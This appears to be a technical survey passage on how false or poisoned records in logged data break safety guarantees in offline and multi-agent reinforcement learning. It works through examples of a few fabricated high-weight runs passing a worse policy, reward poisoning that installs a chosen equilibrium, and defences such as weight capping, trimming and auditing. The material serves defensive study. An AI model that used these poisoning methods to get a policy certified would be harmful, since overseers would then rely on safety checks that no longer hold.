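Every guarantee so far assumes that the log accurately records what happened. Ozisik and Thomas (2020) found in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that a few false records can be enough to break a safety test. False records can also arise without an attack. The paper's examples are an insulin pump that runs with the wrong settings for a morning and a car whose sensors fail in severe weather.

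Researchers usually model corruption as an adversary who sees the whole log and may replace up to a share ε of its records with anything. A guarantee that holds against this adversary also covers accidental errors in up to that share of records, because the adversary could have made the same changes.

### An error that more data cannot remove

Suppose 2% of runs end in a collision, and an adversary may alter 1% of the runs. The adversary can lower the observed rate to 1% by marking half of the collisions as safe. With 10,000 runs, Hoeffding's margin is 1.4 percentage points, so the confidence interval still contains the true rate. With a million runs, the margin shrinks to 0.14 points, and the interval of 0.86% to 1.14% no longer contains the true rate.

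No statistical method can correct for the false runs, because a genuine log from a system with a 1% collision rate would look the same. The operator can only add ε, the fraction of runs that may be false, to the upper bound on the collision rate. A log in which 1% of the runs may be false therefore cannot certify a collision rate below 1%. Certifying a rate of one in a million requires ε to be below one in a million.

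If all calibration runs have equal weight, corrupting a small fraction of them lowers the coverage of conformal prediction by at most about that fraction. With 99 runs, altering two moves the threshold by at most two ranks, so coverage falls from 95% to 93% at worst.

An adversary does more damage by concentrating on a few combinations of state and action. If a log covers 100 combinations, the rarest accounts for at most 1% of the records, and an adversary with ε = 1% can rewrite every record of that combination. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) turns this argument into a lower bound. With S states, A actions and H steps, every algorithm can lose an amount of order SAHε, even if the adversary changes only the rewards.

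With several agents, A is the number of joint actions. Three robots with five actions each have 125 joint actions, so in a problem with one state, altering 0.8% of the records is enough to change all the data on the rarest joint action. In the earlier warehouse example, a robot went out of turn at one crossing in 10,000, so an adversary who alters 0.01% of the crossings can control all the evidence about that deviation.

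### How one false run can pass a bad policy

Importance weights can also give a few runs a large influence on the estimate. In the earlier example of 20 crossings, a run could have a weight of 260. Among 10,000 runs, one false run with that weight and a score of 1 raises the estimated average by 0.026, and ten raise it by 0.26.

Ozisik and Thomas measure this weakness with a number α. Suppose an adversary adds k false runs to n genuine ones, and the safety test then requires the candidate to beat the old policy's return by α. The test is α-secure if a candidate worse than the old policy still passes with probability below δ, whatever the false runs contain. A smaller α means a more robust test. For ordinary importance weights with Hoeffding's inequality and returns between 0 and 1, the test is secure with

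α = w_max × [ k/(n + k) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ) − √( ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k) ) ]

where w_max is the largest possible weight. With w_max = 260 and n = 10,000, ten false runs give an α of about 0.26. Forty give an α above 1, which is more than the whole range of returns.

Many practitioners prefer weighted importance sampling, which divides each weight by the average weight. This keeps every estimate between 0 and 1 and usually makes it more accurate. But a false run with a very large weight can then account for almost the entire estimate.

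Ozisik and Thomas tried the safety test with weighted and ordinary importance sampling in a small grid world and a diabetes simulator. Each experiment used 1,500 genuine runs and a candidate policy worse than the old one. With weighted importance sampling, adding one false run was enough for the candidate to pass in almost every trial. With ordinary importance sampling, it took 49 false runs, or 3.2% of the enlarged log.

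Ordinary weights are not necessarily more robust, despite the higher number. When weights can be very large, the false runs only have to outweigh Hoeffding's margin. In the worst case, this happens once their number, k, exceeds √((n + k) ln(1/δ) / 2), where n is the number of genuine runs. For n = 1,500 and δ = 5%, it takes 49 false runs. For n = 150,000, it takes 475, or 0.3% of the log. More data narrows the margin, so a smaller share of false runs can overcome it.

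The proposed defence, Panacea, caps the weights. The operator chooses an acceptable α and supplies an upper limit on k, and the algorithm calculates the cap from the formula above. With 10,000 genuine runs, up to 100 false ones and α = 0.1, the cap is about 10 instead of 260. Capping also lowers the estimates for good candidates, so the test keeps the old policy more often.

With ordinary weights and α = 0.1, the worse candidate's average bound stayed below the old policy's return for up to 150 false runs, the most tested. With weighted importance sampling and α = 0.01, it took 65 false runs instead of one to defeat the test in the diabetes simulator. A loose setting gives almost no protection, since one false run was again enough in that simulator at α = 1. The guarantee also fails if the operator underestimates k. Ozisik and Thomas suggest using the known error rates of the systems that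 process the data to estimate it.

### Altered rewards and false equilibria

Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an adversary who changes only the recorded rewards can make any chosen joint policy a dominant-strategy equilibrium of the game that the agents learn. The policy then looks stable, because in the learned game each agent's action is the best one whatever the others do.

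Pessimism does not stop an adversary from corrupting the log so that the agents learn a policy the adversary has chosen. If the log contains enough records of every joint action, the adversary can make that policy dominant in every game consistent with the learners' margins of error. A certificate computed from the corrupted log could then show a gap of zero, which would be correct for the altered game, even though the agents in the real game have a lot to gain by deviating.

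Wu and colleagues measure an attack by the total change it makes to the rewards, so their results do not show what share of the records an attacker must change. Changing all the agents' rewards together can require a much smaller total change than attacking each agent separately. For some datasets, though, the change needed grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Learning an equilibrium when some preferences are false

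*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* gives guarantees for a log in which a share ε of the records may be false, for any ε below one half. The log contains no rewards. Each of its m records consists of two runs and n labels, one for each agent, that show which run is better for that agent. The labels are assumed to follow the Bradley–Terry model:

Pr( the label favours run 1 ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(total reward of run 1 − total reward of run 2) ) )

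If run 1 is better by 1, the label favours it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 5, 99.3% of the time. The paper also assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features.

The basic algorithm uses half of the log to estimate each agent's rewards with a method that tolerates false labels. It applies robust regression to the other half to bound every joint policy's equilibrium gap from optimistic and pessimistic values, much as Cui and Du's method for whole policies does. It returns the policy with the smallest bound.

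The robust methods limit how far any single record can move an estimate. Suppose 97 honest records put a payoff between 0.4 and 0.6, and three false ones put it at 100. The plain average is about 3.5. Dropping the three highest and three lowest values returns the average to between 0.4 and 0.6. False values of 0.6 might not be trimmed, but they would move the average by only about 0.003. Trimmed maximum likelihood applies the same idea to preference labels by fitting the rewards without the share ε of records least probable under the fit.

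Trimming is risky in safety work because it can discard a genuine crash as an outlier. If three of the 100 records had shown real crashes with a payoff of −100, the same procedure would have removed them. Ozisik and Thomas similarly note that in safety tests, rare but real events may look fabricated.

### Reading the error rates

If the log has uniform coverage, so that it represents every direction in the space of features, the equilibrium gap is of order

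nε + n/√m

Under unilateral coverage, the order is

n√ε + n/√m

The table shows both for four agents, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Records | No false records | Uniform coverage, ε = 1% | Unilateral coverage, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 1 million | 0.004 | 0.044 | 0.404 |
| 100 million | 0.0004 | 0.040 | 0.400 |

The gap keeps shrinking without false records, but with them it levels off at 0.04, or at 0.4 under unilateral coverage. To lower the 0.4 to 0.04, the operator would have to reduce ε from 1% to 0.01%.

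The square root comes from the regression step. Without uniform coverage, robust regression guarantees only that the average squared error of its predictions is of order ε, so the typical error is of order √ε. Nobody has shown whether the square root is necessary, because the known lower bounds are proportional to ε and assume uniform coverage.

The constants matter a great deal here. In the theorem for uniform coverage, one of the factors that multiply ε is

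exp( H + √ln(n / 2δε) )

With four agents, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, the factor is about 2,600 for five steps and about nine billion for 20. It is so large because nearly all labels agree when one run is much better than another, so they contain little information about how much better it is. At best, the bound is informative for short runs and very small ε. The researchers have not yet implemented the algorithms.

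Measuring corruption by its total amount, ζ, instead of by the share of false records, ε, can give a better rate. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) do this in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*. For a single agent and a linear model with d features, corruption adds an error of order ζd/n, where n is the number of runs, even if the log covers only one good policy. This measure suits a miscalibrated sensor that shifts every reward by 0.001, because ε is then 100% but ζ is small.

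Ye and colleagues give less weight to records that would have an unusually large influence on the fit. In tests on corrupted data, a practical version of this method outperformed the previous best uncertainty-based method by 104%. The theorem requires the operator to know ζ. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) proves a similar error term under uniform coverage for a method that first learns a model of the environment.

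### The price in computation

The basic algorithm has to evaluate every joint policy, and four robots with five actions in each of 100 states have more than 10²⁷⁹ deterministic joint policies. The 2026 paper therefore also gives a faster algorithm, which finds a coarse correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. At each time step, it simulates T rounds of play in which the agents adjust their strategies based on past results. The simulation adds an error of order n²/T to the bound for unilateral coverage.

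The running time is then quasi-polynomial, with a term of order (nd)^log(1/ε). If the logarithm is natural, that term is about a trillion for n = 4 agents, d = 100 features and ε = 1%, and about a million times larger for ε = 0.1%. The guaranteed running time therefore gets longer when the data is assumed to be cleaner.

Single-agent learning involves a similar trade-off. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies problems with more features than recorded runs, where only a few features matter. Without uniform coverage, the paper's most accurate estimator has a squared error of order ε but is intractable in general, while a polynomial-time estimator has a squared error of order √ε. At ε = 1%, the typical errors are 0.1 and 0.32, again ignoring constants.

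### When whole data sources may lie

False records do less harm if they all come from a few identifiable sources. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, consider m sources, of which a share α may be "Byzantine", meaning that they may report anything and may collude. For each quantity the learner needs, the algorithm computes a confidence interval from every source. It then averages the estimates from the largest group of sources whose intervals all share a point.

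As honest sources collect more data, their intervals narrow around the true value. A corrupted source then either reports a clearly different value, in which case the algorithm drops it, or reports nearly the same value and does little harm. The error therefore shrinks towards zero, which it cannot do when the false records are scattered through the whole log.

Suppose ten warehouses record the payoff of the same action, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and two of them report false data. Ignoring constant factors, the error in the estimated payoff is about 0.03 with 100 records per warehouse and 0.003 with 10,000. If instead 20% of the records in every warehouse were false, the error would stay at about 0.1 or more, regardless of how many records there were.

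The method needs at least 2αm + 1 sources with records of a given action in a given state, or five of the ten warehouses here. An operator will seldom have that many for rare deviations. A single very large source does not help, because the algorithm treats the four largest sources as if they were only as large as the fifth. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can fully exploit the extra data.

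Their learning guarantee requires α to be below one third and covers a single decision process, not a game. It also assumes that all honest sources record the same environment. The algorithm may discard honest records from the one warehouse with a slippery floor, and it may keep false records if most of the robots share a sensor fault.

### What an operator can check

A guarantee that doesn't state a corruption level ε assumes that every record is genuine. The operator usually has to supply ε because no algorithm can adapt to an unknown ε when data coverage is only partial, as Zhang and colleagues prove.

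An auditor can estimate ε by comparing a random sample of records with independent evidence, such as video. If all 300 records in a sample are genuine, then by the zero-failure rule ε is at most 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that ε is at most 0.01% with the same confidence takes 30,000 records, all genuine. The 5% chance that this bound is wrong adds to the δ of the guarantee.

Logging provenance also helps, because an operator who knows which device, software version and policy produced each run can compare sources and exclude a faulty one. A digital signature made at the time of recording can reveal later changes to the data, but not errors in the original sensor readings.

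When a safety test uses importance weights, the operator can inspect the most heavily weighted runs and repeat the test without them. If the candidate policy fails the repeated test, the operator can reject it. This check can only turn an approval into a rejection, so it does not increase the probability of approving a bad policy.
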